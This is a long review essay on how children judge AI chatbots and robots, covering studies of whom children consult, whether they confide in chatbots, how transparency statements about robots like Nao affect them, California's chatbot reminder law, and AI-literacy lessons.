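In September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published the best test of whom children consult about other people, a study from Uppsala University in Sweden. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child could consult a parent, who was on a smartphone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad.

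The researchers gave ChatGPT each child's name and interests. The child chatted with it for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration. The child then heard 21 questions and chose who should answer each one. Seven were about facts, such as the distance to the moon, and seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone keeps looking at you without speaking. The researchers muted the microphones between turns, so a child could choose ChatGPT without the parent knowing.

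The researchers scored each set of questions from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). The table converts the average scores into the number of questions children gave to ChatGPT.

| Questions given to ChatGPT, out of 7 | Age 6 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Understanding other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Astor and colleagues expected children to prefer ChatGPT for factual questions and their parents for questions about their own lives, but made no prediction for questions about other people. Children chose ChatGPT slightly more often for questions about other people than for factual ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have treated a question about a puzzling classmate much like one about the distance to the moon, as something a knowledgeable source could answer.

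One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." This is a sensible way to divide questions, since a parent, unlike ChatGPT, was there when the child said their first word. It works less well for questions about why someone is staring, because the answer depends on who is staring and what happened at school that day, and a parent is more likely to know some of this. Astor and colleagues also worry that children who learn to interpret people with ChatGPT's help may start to talk about people the way it does.

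Eighty-two per cent of the children, including 94 per cent of the eight-year-olds, said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, so warning them of this would have taught them little. Yet only one eight-year-old thought their parent knew more than ChatGPT. Whether lessons can teach children to check its answers is a separate question.

Astor and colleagues did not ask the children why they chose as they did, so it is unclear whether children who consulted ChatGPT about people thought it understood feelings or used it as they would a dictionary. One six-year-old attributed an intention to ChatGPT, explaining its mistakes by saying "he just lied", and another said that everyone can make mistakes.

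Novelty could have raised the scores too, since the children had just spent five minutes with a talking iPad that had information about their interests. The researchers tested the two age groups in separate waves, so differences between the groups may not be due to age. All the families came from one Swedish university city.

The results also don't show whom children would tell their secrets. The researchers wrote the questions, so a child who asked about a stare revealed nothing about their own life. Children who chose a parent for personal questions were choosing the person who knew the answers, which is different from choosing whom to confide in.

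### Telling a machine a secret

Many children take personal matters to chatbots. In Britain, the online safety organisation Internet Matters (2025) found that 23 per cent of children who used AI chatbots had asked them for advice. It also found that 35 per cent of these users said chatting with one felt like talking to a friend, as did 50 per cent of vulnerable children. Twelve per cent of users talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to.

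The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports on a much larger survey of 39,761 Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12. About 21 per cent had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships, and these pupils were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated.

Nomisha Kurian, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks children are particularly likely to treat chatbots as lifelike confidants. Her study, summarised in the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*, draws on cases in which children's conversations with AI went wrong. These cases show that confiding in a chatbot can be dangerous, but not that children confide in it because they think it has feelings.

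The surveys cannot settle this either. The British percentages do not show whether the children who felt they were talking to a friend were the ones who asked for advice. Even if they were, loneliness could explain both, since a lonely child has more reason to treat a chatbot as a companion and fewer people to turn to.

Some children may confide in a chatbot because they think it has *no* feelings. A diary is a good place for secrets partly because it cannot be shocked or disappointed. Internet Matters lists a non-judgemental space for questions among the benefits of chatbots, and a child who is sure that a chatbot has no mind has the most reason to see it as non-judgemental. This is also consistent with the view that children respond socially to chatbots without believing they have minds.

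The Robovie interviews offer a little evidence that trusting a robot with a secret does not depend on thinking it can feel. Among the fifteen-year-olds, 15 of 30 said they could trust Robovie with a secret but only 13 said it had feelings, so at least two of those who said they could trust it did not clearly say it had feelings. The share who said it had feelings was 24 percentage points lower at fifteen than at nine, while the share who said they could trust it with a secret was only 10 points lower. With 30 children at each age, this contrast could easily be due to chance. The children also said only what they could do, which is weaker evidence than actually telling the robot a secret.

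Stower's team also asked children aged three to six whom they would rather tell a secret. The team concluded that children's ideas about a robot's reliability were separate from how much they wanted it as a companion. This is another reason not to infer one kind of trust from the other.

There is less evidence about what children actually tell a machine. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* compared language models with people as interviewers of children who had witnessed a staged event. In its first experiment, children talked more and gave more detailed answers in the interviews that used a language model. They did not like one kind of interviewer more than the other, so liking the interviewer probably does not explain the difference, though better questions might. However, the children had no reason to keep the staged event to themselves.

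The closest evidence for a link between attribution and social trust is an experiment by van Straten and colleagues with children aged eight to ten. When a robot told the children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities, they reported trusting it less and feeling less close to it. Hoehl and colleagues write that the children's tendency to anthropomorphise statistically accounted for part of this change. If that is right, attributions affect how close a child feels to a robot, but this does not show that they affect how much the child tells it.

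No study seems to measure how much feeling children attribute to a chatbot and then record what they confide in it. Researchers at the Australian National University are looking for children aged nine to twelve who have AI friends or talk to AI about their feelings. Amy Dawel, who leads the project, says in ANU Reporter's *We need to chat to our kids about AI chatbots* that "we urgently need to know more about how AI is impacting children". Interviews with these children could reveal why they do so. To find out whether attributions affect confiding, researchers would also need to study children who use chatbots but do not confide in them.

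Researchers could also adapt Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's method. All the children would talk to the same chatbot, but some would first hear that it can feel sad and others that it cannot. Each child would know a harmless secret, such as what is inside a present for a friend, and the researchers would count how many told the chatbot. A third group could hear that a company stores everything children tell the chatbot. This would separate the effect of children's ideas about the chatbot's feelings from the effect of their ideas about who else might find out.

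Children's ideas about who else might find out could matter more. Girouard and Gelman taught people aged four and over how location trackers work, checked that they understood, and asked whether it was acceptable to track someone else's belongings. Children under about eleven thought almost entirely about finding lost things and showed no unease. They gave similar answers about a stranger looking at photos someone had stored online. Adults consistently objected to the tracking, for instance because a thief or a stalker could use it.

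A child who sees no harm in strangers looking at stored photos may see none in telling a chatbot about a family quarrel, whether or not they think it cares. Some children do see the risk. A Scottish ten-year-old worried that secrets told to one Alexa would reach others, and persuading her that Alexa has no feelings would not have removed that worry, because it was about the network. If a child is too embarrassed to confide in a chatbot, persuading them that it feels nothing could even lead them to confide more, when the teacher wants them to confide less.

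## Whether telling children what a machine is changes their view of it

An adult who thinks a child has the wrong idea about a machine can tell the child what the machine is. Such a transparency statement takes a few seconds, and researchers can test its effect by making it to a randomly chosen group of children and not to others who meet the same machine. Most of the evidence with children comes from four such experiments, which included 610 children in total and all used a robot.

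### A friend or a robot

*Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) tested the mildest way of telling children what a machine is. In the Boston area, 22 children aged three to seven played for about ten minutes with Tega, a fluffy robot that a researcher secretly operated. An experimenter introduced Tega to some children as a companion, saying, for example, "Make sure you tell your new friend how to play, okay?" The others heard "You are going to play a game with it". Neither group heard anything about whether Tega could think or feel.

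The introduction made no difference to what the children said about Tega. Across both groups, 94 per cent said it could be their friend, 74 per cent said it could think, and every child said it could be happy. The two groups also talked, smiled and laughed about equally, and were equally likely to say goodbye. As in the Robovie experiment, the researchers had someone interrupt the robot's last turn in a game and say it was time to put Tega in its box. Most children in both groups thought this was fine. The researchers suggest that children this young defer to adults, though some children said it was fine because Tega lives in the box.

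The children's behaviour differed only in where they looked. When the robot and child looked at funny pictures together, children introduced to Tega as "the robot" spent 46 per cent of the time looking at it, compared with 34 per cent for those introduced to it as a "friend". In one turn of the later game the pattern reversed, with 20 per cent for "the robot" and 49 per cent for the "friend". Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the first group stared because a machine seemed more novel, and that the second looked more because people look at those they are talking to. If children may look longer for either reason, looking time is poor evidence of what they think the robot is.

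Six of the 11 parents in the "friend" group remarked, without being asked, that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, and no parent in the other group did. But the recordings show no difference in how much the children talked.

The researchers had only about 11 children in each group, so they could have detected only very large effects. Their results are therefore weak evidence that such introductions do nothing, and no evidence about what a more explicit statement would do.

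### Telling children what Nao lacks

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues thought that earlier attempts to explain robots to children had given them the wrong information. Children at MIT went on treating Cog as a companion after a demonstration of how it worked. In a study by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children watched someone program a robot and still credited it with feelings and free will. Since children can accept that people build and control a robot and also think it has a mind, van Straten and colleagues decided to tell them directly which human psychological capacities the robot lacked. On the lack-of-knowledge view, it would be better to explain the mechanism.

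In one study, 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spent about twelve minutes with a robot called Nao, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she used the interruptions to explain what Nao lacked. When Nao asked about favourite colours, for example, she said that "robots don't have favorite things". Later she said that it was made of plastic and wires and could not be happy or sad, that it would not notice losing a game, and that it could not think about itself or other people. With the other half, she made equally long remarks about other things, such as how many colours there are.

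She also gave demonstrations. When Nao asked about food, she invited the child to answer "pizza", and Nao could not reply sensibly because it had lines only for fries and pancakes. She turned Nao round, and it kept talking with its back to the child. This was closer to a short lesson than a single statement, so the experiment cannot show what effect the statements would have had without the demonstrations.

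A second researcher interviewed each child straight afterwards.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Unrelated remarks | Told what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao chooses, thinks, has feelings and knows it is a robot | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like a person, not a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
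| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference except the one for closeness was statistically significant. The drop in the first row is about three times the typical spread of scores within a group, but the questions used to measure it closely matched what the experimenter had said. She told children that Nao could not think for itself or choose what to do, and the interviewer then asked whether Nao could think for itself and whether it chose what it did. A child could have scored low by remembering what she said, without having changed their mind.

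Van Straten and colleagues saw this problem and included the second measure as a check. Its questions were less similar to the experimenter's remarks, but one asked whether Nao is like a machine, which the experimenter had told the children. A better check is a scale from 1 (a picture of two people) to 9 (a picture of a laptop), on which children placed Nao. Children who had heard unrelated remarks averaged 5.0, and those who had heard what Nao lacks averaged 6.0. After 14 corrections in twelve minutes, children placed Nao only a little nearer the laptop than the people. Some may have been judging its looks, since Nao has arms, legs and a face.

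Adults who worry about children becoming attached to robots will care most about the result for closeness. Van Straten and colleagues conclude that children's feelings of friendship do not depend on how humanlike they think the robot is, noting that children of this age also feel close to television characters, animals and favourite toys. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show it. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.38 for the drop in closeness, so closeness may not have fallen at all or may have fallen almost as much as trust did.

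Children who had heard what Nao lacks trusted it less, but still gave it nearly 4 out of 5. They answered four questions about whether Nao was honest, was trustworthy, could keep a secret and was someone they could trust. The researchers suggest that some children may have trusted Nao less because it had not mentioned its limitations, so the experimenter seemed to be exposing it. If so, those children trusted Nao less because they thought it had enough of a mind to hide something.

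### Showing the operator, and letting the robot speak for itself

The experimenter told children that the computer inside the robot Nao determined what it did, but not that an assistant in the same room was operating it. *The wizard and I* (Van Straten, Peter, Kühne and Barco, 2022) tested the effect of revealing the operator, with 168 children aged seven to ten. Some knew that a person was operating Nao and others did not. Nao also described itself to some children in each group.

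Children who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less humanlike than the other children did, but no less alive. They felt just as close to Nao, trusted it as much, and had as strong a sense of being in someone's company. When Nao described itself, children thought it was less similar to them, but this did not affect how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it.

The children who met Robovie would therefore probably have thought it had less of a mind if they had known about its hidden operator. That supports the idea that children can learn to attribute a machine's abilities to the people behind it. Children's trust in Nao and closeness to it did not change, but this is harder to interpret, because a child who knows that a person is choosing Nao's actions has a real person to trust. The finding does not apply to chatbots, because no operator chooses their replies.

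In 2020 the team chose an adult to tell children what the robot was, because they expected children to find her more credible and thought that a robot explaining its own lack of self-awareness would seem self-aware. In *Transparent robots* (2023), Van Straten, Peter and Kühne nevertheless tested a robot that explained itself, with 276 children aged eight to ten. The children trusted the robot less, and felt less close to it, if it told them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities.

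A mediation analysis linked both effects to lower anthropomorphism, and also linked the drop in closeness to children seeing the robot as less like themselves. This is the best evidence that a transparency statement can weaken a child's attachment to a machine by changing what the child thinks it is. It is not conclusive, because the statement could have lowered anthropomorphism and closeness separately. Children could find it unfriendly for a robot to say it has no feelings, and feel less close to it without changing their beliefs about it.

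The two experiments had somewhat different results on closeness. The 2023 experiment had nearly twice as many children, so it could detect a smaller drop. Hearing the information from the robot itself might also have a stronger effect than hearing it from an adult nearby. Van Straten's doctoral thesis, *The next best friend* (2021), concludes that transparency can change how children see and relate to a robot to some extent, without preventing a relationship altogether. The 2023 result is consistent with this, since children can feel less close to a robot and still feel some closeness.

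Nobody seems to have retested these children a week or a month later, so it is unknown whether the effect of a statement lasts beyond the day of the experiment. It might not, because the machine will behave as before the next time they talk to it, and an adult may not be there to remind them what it is. In the 2020 experiment, a later test would have been pointless, because once everyone in a class had taken part, the researchers told all of them what Nao lacks. That was fair to the children, but it left no uninformed group for comparison.

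### What children say and what they do

The Amsterdam experiments show clearly that statements about a machine change children's answers. The evidence on behaviour comes only from Kory Westlund and colleagues, whose introductions were too mild and whose groups were too small to settle much. Nobody has told children explicitly whether a machine has feelings and then recorded what they do. Van Straten and colleagues chose questionnaires in 2020 partly because observation takes longer and partly because trust and closeness are hard to observe.

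If children respond socially to machines without believing they have minds, telling them what a machine is should greatly change what they say about it but barely change how they treat it. The 2020 results seem to fit this prediction, with a huge drop in anthropomorphism, a moderate one in trust and little or none in closeness. But the drops were also smaller for questions less similar to the experimenter's statements, which is what we would see if children were repeating what she had said. Only a record of the children's behaviour could distinguish between these explanations.

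Some evidence from adults suggests that what people are told can affect behaviour they do not deliberately control. Kory Westlund and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stenzel and others told participants that a humanoid robot was either an intelligent agent or a device that only followed commands. In a reaction-time task that people usually do faster with a human partner, participants who thought the robot was intelligent were faster. What children are told might influence their gaze in a similar way, which is one reason not to dismiss the looking times altogether.

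### Disclaimers and the word "I"

Much of the script that worked with Nao would be false for a language-model chatbot. The experimenter told children that they could not really talk to Nao because it could not respond to whatever came to mind, and she demonstrated this with the pizza. A chatbot can talk about pizza. An adult can still say that a chatbot has no feelings, but cannot easily demonstrate it, and the chatbot's next sympathetic reply may seem to contradict the adult. Van Straten and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, writing that what counts as transparent information may change as robots do.

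No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned children to chatbots with or without a disclaimer. Jayathilake and Ma's review found that children notice disclaimers. A child who can recite the disclaimer knows what adults want them to know, but may have stopped paying attention to it.

Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, propose a stronger approach, modelled on research into misinformation. A teacher would first explain how chatbots work and why they make things up, and perhaps also that people tend to see minds where there are none. The class would then see a small example of the problem, such as a chatbot's analysis of *Hamlet* that discusses a scene Shakespeare never wrote. The proposal is untested, and it aims mainly to make students less trusting of what chatbots tell them, so a student could learn to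 check every reply and still think that the chatbot likes her.

Two experiments suggest different things about how well a warning could work. In one, people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, though there were none. Those told that an encounter was 95 per cent likely "saw" more beings than those told it was 5 per cent likely, and this expectation had more effect than whether mist obscured the view. So what people hear beforehand can change what they perceive. In the other, infants of about one year watched an adult talk to a furry box that beeped back in turn. When the box rotated, they followed its "gaze", as they would a person's. If taking turns in conversation is enough to make a baby treat a box as an agent, a child may go on feeling that someone is there despite repeated on-screen messages that no one is.

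Designers could instead remove some of the cues. England's Department for Education has issued guidance that conversational AI tools for learning should not call themselves "I", out of concern that children will form unhealthy relationships with them. *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) discusses two relevant studies, both with adults only. In one, a chatbot seemed no more humanlike or trustworthy when it called itself "I" than when it called itself "The system", but adding a voice made it seem more human. In the other, using a more expressive voice did not leave people with worse wellbeing than using text, and how much they used the chatbot and how they perceived it mattered more.

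Hills and Henkel conclude that rules about wording may miss the underlying safety concerns. When Henkel's team built Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp, they concentrated on keeping the conversation on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult. A five-year-old might react to "I" differently from an adult who has read thousands of automated messages, but pronouns seem a minor cue beside the others in children's chatbots. Fluffo, the character Kim and colleagues used, would still have had a name, a face and an invented home if it had called itself "the system".

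### California's three-hour reminder

California has put the transparency statement into law. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can sustain something like a relationship with a user. A company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is interacting with AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also by default show a notice at least every three hours, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". For users of any age, a company must say that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in January 2026.

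Before passing SB 243, the California Legislature dropped a requirement to send the periodic reminders to users not known to be minors, and exempted some smart speakers and video games. The words "knows is a minor" left a gap, since children could lie about their age and companies did not have to ask. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that the act requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone. Companies therefore have to read SB 243's reminder requirement together with the newer act.

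The experiments give the Californian reminder little support. Its legal wording identifies what the chatbot is, much as the experimenter in Kory Westlund and colleagues' study called Tega a robot. Most children already know this, as the Scottish survey found for Alexa. The statements that changed Dutch children's answers denied that the robot could think or feel, and the Californian notice includes no such denial.

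The timing is also very different. Van Straten and colleagues' experimenter spoke more than once a minute, while a child who chats for forty minutes every evening might never reach the three-hour mark, depending on how the company decides when a conversation has ended. The experimenter was an adult in the room, whereas a notice on a screen is easy to swipe away. The children in the Amsterdam experiments were seven to ten years old, so the results cannot show how a fifteen-year-old who has talked to the same companion for months would respond.

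None of this shows that the reminder is useless. It is easy to give, and people have a good claim to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change how they feel. But a legislature that wants to reduce children's attachment to chatbots can cite only the 2023 experiment, in which a robot told children in person that it lacked human capacities.

The instruction to take a break may do more than the rest of the notice. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the laws Newsom signed in September 2026 also limit chatbot sessions. These limits work the same way whether the child thinks the chatbot is a friend or a program.

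## Whether AI lessons change what children attribute to machines

A lesson can teach a child much more about machines than a notice on a screen or a sentence from an adult, because children can program a robot themselves, watch it go wrong and work out why. If children misjudge machines because they do not know how machines work, a few hours of such lessons should lead them to attribute less to machines. Researchers have tested this with children and teenagers aged four to eighteen, mostly in pre/post studies, which measure the same children before and after a lesson. In some of these studies, the children thought more highly of the machine's abilities after the lesson than before.

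### Explaining a robot's behaviour

In *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, Levy and Mioduser (2007) taught six Israeli kindergartners, aged five and six, to program a Lego robot. Each child worked alone with an adult for five sessions, about a week apart. The children dragged icons on a screen to make rules for the robot, such as going forward when its light sensor detects light. At each stage the adult also showed them the robot doing something they had not programmed and asked them to explain it.

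In the easiest task, the robot followed a torch out of a dark cave. Three of the five children with recorded answers explained this purely in terms of lights, sensors and the computer. In the next task, the robot crossed a sheet of white paper until it reached a dark rug, then kept to the edge of the paper. Nobody gave a purely mechanical explanation. A girl named Naomi said that "he doesn't want to see the rug". In the last and hardest task, two of the six children explained the robot mechanically, one spoke only of what the robot wanted, and three mixed the two kinds of explanation.

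Levy and Mioduser think that children say a robot wants something when they find its behaviour too complicated to describe rule by rule. Naomi's sentence about the rug sums up two rules in a few words. When the adult broke the problem into parts, for instance by asking what the robot did on the rug, 19 of the children's 22 explanations were purely mechanical. In a later session, Naomi said the robot wanted to walk on the black squares, then within minutes described how it moved on each colour when the adult asked. Her first answer is therefore poor evidence that she thought the robot had wishes.

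*A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019) summarises Levy and Mioduser's work as showing that children went back to psychological explanations for robots they had not programmed. If so, programming a robot would do little to change how a child thinks about Alexa. But Levy and Mioduser used only one robot and did not report a comparison between robots the children had and had not programmed. *Making Sense by Building Sense* (Mioduser and Levy, 2010) reports a closer comparison, in which the same six children explained behaviours they had programmed in more mechanical terms than behaviours an adult had demonstrated.

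Kuperman and Mioduser (2012), in *Kindergarten Children's Perceptions of "Anthropomorphic Artifacts" with Adaptive Behavior*, made the comparison in ten other kindergartners, who watched the robot in some tasks and programmed it in others. They sorted 684 of the children's statements by whether the statements explained the robot in human terms, such as knowing and deciding, or in technological terms, such as sensors and rules.

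| Percentage of statements in human terms | While watching | While programming |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 48 | 36 |
| One rule and a reusable routine | 46 | 37 |
| Two rules | 64 | 30 |
| All tasks | 50 | 34 |

The gap is widest in the two-rule task, but the children made only 22 statements while watching it. They also attended a kindergarten that had spent five years developing a curriculum on technology. The conversation with the adult may account for much of the difference too. An adult who asks what the robot should do on the black area is asking for a rule, and a child who has just put that rule on the screen can read it off.

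Even while programming, the children used human terms in a third of their statements. Kuperman and Mioduser think this was often just a convenient way to talk. When the robot got through its maze, one child said "I have left the maze", explaining, "because I've directed him".

In *5-7 Year Old Children's Conceptions of Behaving Artifacts*, Spektor-Precel and Mioduser (2015) examined whether programming itself makes a difference. They randomly assigned 24 children either to program a robot or to watch one that the experimenter had programmed out of sight, and tested them before and after. One question was about a boy whose robot went backwards after he set it to go forward. The correct answer attributed this to the programming, not the robot's will.

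Both groups did better on the second test. Programming seemed to help more than watching only on the most complicated questions. Every child had done one or the other, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sessions rather than from taking a similar test twice. A higher score also did not mean that a child attributed less of a mind to the robot. To score well, children had to deny that a robot has a will but accept that it makes decisions. On a question about which colour of balloon a robot would pick by day and by night, the right answer was that a suitably programmed robot would check the light and decide.

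### A robot that "thinks"

Williams and colleagues designed PopBots, a set of lessons for children too young to read, and tested them with 80 children aged four to six in five classes around Boston. The children built robots from Lego and a smartphone and did three activities of 10 to 15 minutes each. In one, they entered the rules of rock-paper-scissors and played against the robot, which predicted each child's next move from earlier ones and announced its prediction. In another, they sorted some foods into healthy and unhealthy, and the robot sorted the rest by their similarity to those. In the third, the robot turned a child's tune into a happier or sadder one.

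Before and after the lessons, the children played a game in which two cartoon monsters disagreed about robots. The child sided with one monster or chose a place in the middle. There were five disagreements:

- whether robots always follow rules
- whether they are smarter than the child
- whether they can learn new things
- whether they are more like toys or people
- whether they are more like children or adults

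Answers to two of the five questions changed significantly. After the lessons, fewer children said that robots always follow the rules (p = 0.039), and more said that robots are like adults (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the lessons had made no difference. Testing five questions makes a fluke more likely, so a common correction lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.01, and only the second change meets it. Neither change is what we would expect if learning about robots leads children to see them as mere machines. Williams and colleagues suggest that the music activity, in which the robot seemed creative, persuaded some children that robots can break rules.

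The researchers also gave the children a quiz on how the robot worked. Among the quarter with the best scores, 73 per cent then said that robots are more like people than toys. Among the quarter with the worst scores, 53 per cent said that robots are more like toys. The children who understood the robot best were the most likely to compare it to a person, which does not fit well with the view that children credit machines with minds because they do not understand them.

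Some of the difference may be due to age. After the lessons, 80 per cent of the younger children said that robots are more like toys, compared with 15 per cent of the older ones, and the older children did slightly better on the quiz. Each quarter also had only about 20 children. The comparison uses answers from after the lessons, so the best scorers may already have thought robots were like people before the lessons began.

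The wording of the PopBots lessons probably mattered too. The quiz asked which food "the robot think[s] is most like a tomato", and what the robot would play in rock paper scissors if it thought a girl was about to play paper. Williams and colleagues chose this wording because they expected children to find an algorithm easier to follow if it was described as a robot's thoughts. They were surprised that 28 of the 39 children who had failed a standard false-belief question got the question about paper right, and concluded that the lessons had improved the children's theory of mind. A simpler explanation is that the children knew scissors beat paper. But if a lesson teaches children to work out what a robot thinks, it is not surprising that its best pupils say robots are like people. The AILit Framework would instead have a class discuss whether the phrase "AI thinks" is misleading.

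The youngest children's combination of answers is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Most said that robots are toys, more than half said that robots are smarter than they themselves were, and they saw no contradiction in this. Weisman's distinction would lead us to expect these answers, because a child can decide what kind of thing a robot is without deciding what it can do.

The lessons also had a limited reach. After the activities, a six-year-old named Jane told a researcher that the robots in the classroom were just toys. "The only real robots are in movies," she said. If she didn't count PopBots as real robots, what she learned about them may not have changed her ideas about real ones.

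PopBots took up less than an hour of teaching, so a longer course might do more. In *AI literacy curriculum and its relation to children's perceptions of robots*, Su and Yang (2024) tried an eight-week curriculum with 26 four-year-olds in Hong Kong. The children learned through stories and play and used Teachable Machine, a simple tool for training a program to recognise things. Su and Yang report that the children's "perceptions of robots" increased, but their attitudes to engineering and science did not change significantly. Twenty-two of the 26 parents thought their children's knowledge, skills and attitudes had improved. Su and Yang describe the curriculum as a promising way to encourage favourable attitudes to AI. However, a child can come to like robots more without gaining a more accurate idea of them. If liking robots makes children more willing to see them as friends, such lessons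 could lead children to attribute more to machines.

### Older children who train and program AI

Druga and Ko taught 52 children aged seven to twelve at four after-school programmes and community centres in Massachusetts. The children first met Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo. Over the following weeks they trained AI systems and wrote programs that used them. In one activity, they typed examples of funny and serious messages, trained a model to tell the two apart, and made an on-screen character react to each. One of the youngest, who had not known that computers need teaching, said, "I thought computers, once they were invented, knew stuff."

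Snow prevented the last session at one of the four sites, so the before-and-after answers come from the other three. The children placed stickers to show whether they thought a device was smart, understood them, would remember them, cared about them and was friendly. Druga and Ko set their significance threshold at 0.01 because they were testing five questions. The only change that met it was that children were more likely afterwards to say the device would not remember them (p = 0.004). They were also less likely to call it friendly (p = 0.017), which Druga and Ko count as significant even though it missed their threshold. Children's views on whether the devices understood them or cared about them did not change reliably.

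Even the first result needs some caution, because Druga and Ko used a statistical test meant for two separate groups of people, not for the same people asked twice. This usually makes a real change harder to detect, so a better test might have found more. But some children missed the final session, so the two sets of answers did not come from exactly the same children, and those who kept coming may have differed from those who stopped.

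"It won't remember me" is also not clearly the better answer, since Alexa can store a user's name and Jibo could learn to recognise faces. An eight-year-old explained that a robot has many things programmed into it and "doesn't have to remember them", unlike people. The child was contrasting two ways of keeping information and did not seem to think the robot would forget.

The children's comments in discussion changed more clearly than their sticker placements. Early on, one explained that Alexa had not played a song because "she did not listen". By the end, many explained the devices by how people had programmed or trained them, and some who still called a device friendly said that someone had programmed it to be. Research from the 1990s had led Druga and Ko to look for this shift of credit from the device to its programmer. The stickers could not show it, because a child who thought a device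 was friendly would put the sticker in the same place whether they credited the device or its programmer.

In *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021) predicted that students who understood the logic behind Alexa would find it less intelligent, alive and human-like, and feel less close to it. They taught 47 students aged 11 to 18, mostly from schools with many low-income families, for two and a half hours a day over five days on Zoom. The students learned how conversational AI works, discussed its ethics and built their own Alexa programs, including a calculator and a "Meme Maker".

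On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' average rating of Alexa as "intelligent" rose from 5.6 to 6.0, and their average rating for closeness rose from 3.0 to 3.5. Both changes are significant (p = 0.003), even after correcting for the number of questions (eight). None of the other ratings changed significantly. The students initially rated Alexa 2.9 for "alive", 4.2 for "human-like" and 6.1 for "smarter than me".

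By Friday, these students knew much more about Alexa than they had on Monday, and they rated it as more intelligent. Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that this was because the students had discovered how complicated it is. That seems reasonable, since people who try to write a program that understands speech soon see how hard it is. The higher rating may therefore reflect better understanding, as long as "intelligence" means what a system can do. It does not show that the students thought Alexa had more of an inner life, and their rating for "alive" did not rise significantly.

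The increase in closeness is harder to interpret. Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that Alexa seemed less separate from the students once it depended on their programs. But people often feel attached to something they have spent a week making. Each student in the first of the two workshops had also received a free Echo Dot, and an Amazon education programme had recruited the teachers and helped to fund the work. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether any of this affected the ratings.

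After the lessons, the students used more words such as "program" and "learn" in their written definitions of AI, and fewer of them described it as being like a human. But the same students rated Alexa about as human-like as before, so the definitions alone are weak evidence that the lessons reduced anthropomorphism. Some of the change in definitions may also come from missing answers, because 45 students wrote definitions before the lessons and 38 afterwards.

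Students who had programmed more before the workshop tended to find Alexa more human-like, both at the beginning and at the end. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what the lack-of-knowledge view predicts.

### A trial with twelve classes

The best-designed study so far is *Does Any AI-Based Activity Contribute to Develop AI Conception?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2024). It involved twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes from two schools in Turin, Italy, that served very different communities. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to an AI course, while the other half continued their ordinary lessons. Before and after the course, all the children answered the questionnaire that Manzi's team had used for robots. The final sample was 192 children, with an average age of 11.

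Over the course's four lessons, the children programmed a small robot called Codey Rocky to exchange messages with a cartoon panda on a tablet, avoid obstacles, follow a black line on the floor and obey spoken commands. Baldoni and colleagues wanted to know whether this would be enough for children to see AI as a tool and not as "something magic", and concluded that it was not. They think working with educational robots may give children practical skills but does not properly convey what an artificial or a human mind is.

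Because the researchers assigned the classes at random, this is better evidence than any of the pre/post studies. But all twelve classes had three programming lessons before the first test, and in the third they met the robot and programmed its buttons. The trial therefore tested only whether four more lessons made a further difference, which is a narrower question than its title suggests. If the children's ideas changed during that third lesson, they changed in both groups, and the trial could not detect it.

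Those lessons also taught little about the kind of AI behind chatbots. The children wrote rules for a robot to follow, such as turning when its sensor detects an obstacle. They used speech recognition as a ready-made block, but did not learn how a system learns from examples. None of the lesson topics covered whether a robot can feel.

The researchers also dropped 33 of the 115 children in the comparison group (29 per cent), but only 11 of the 121 who took the AI course (9 per cent). One reason for dropping a child was missing more than a quarter of the lessons. A child in the comparison group, which had three lessons, would exceed that limit by missing one, while a child on the seven-lesson AI course would have to miss two. This may explain the difference, and it means that the comparison group kept only children who attended every lesson.

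No controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what children attribute to machines before and after AI lessons, so there is no comparable evidence about lessons on the language-model chatbots that children now use.

### What the before-and-after studies leave open

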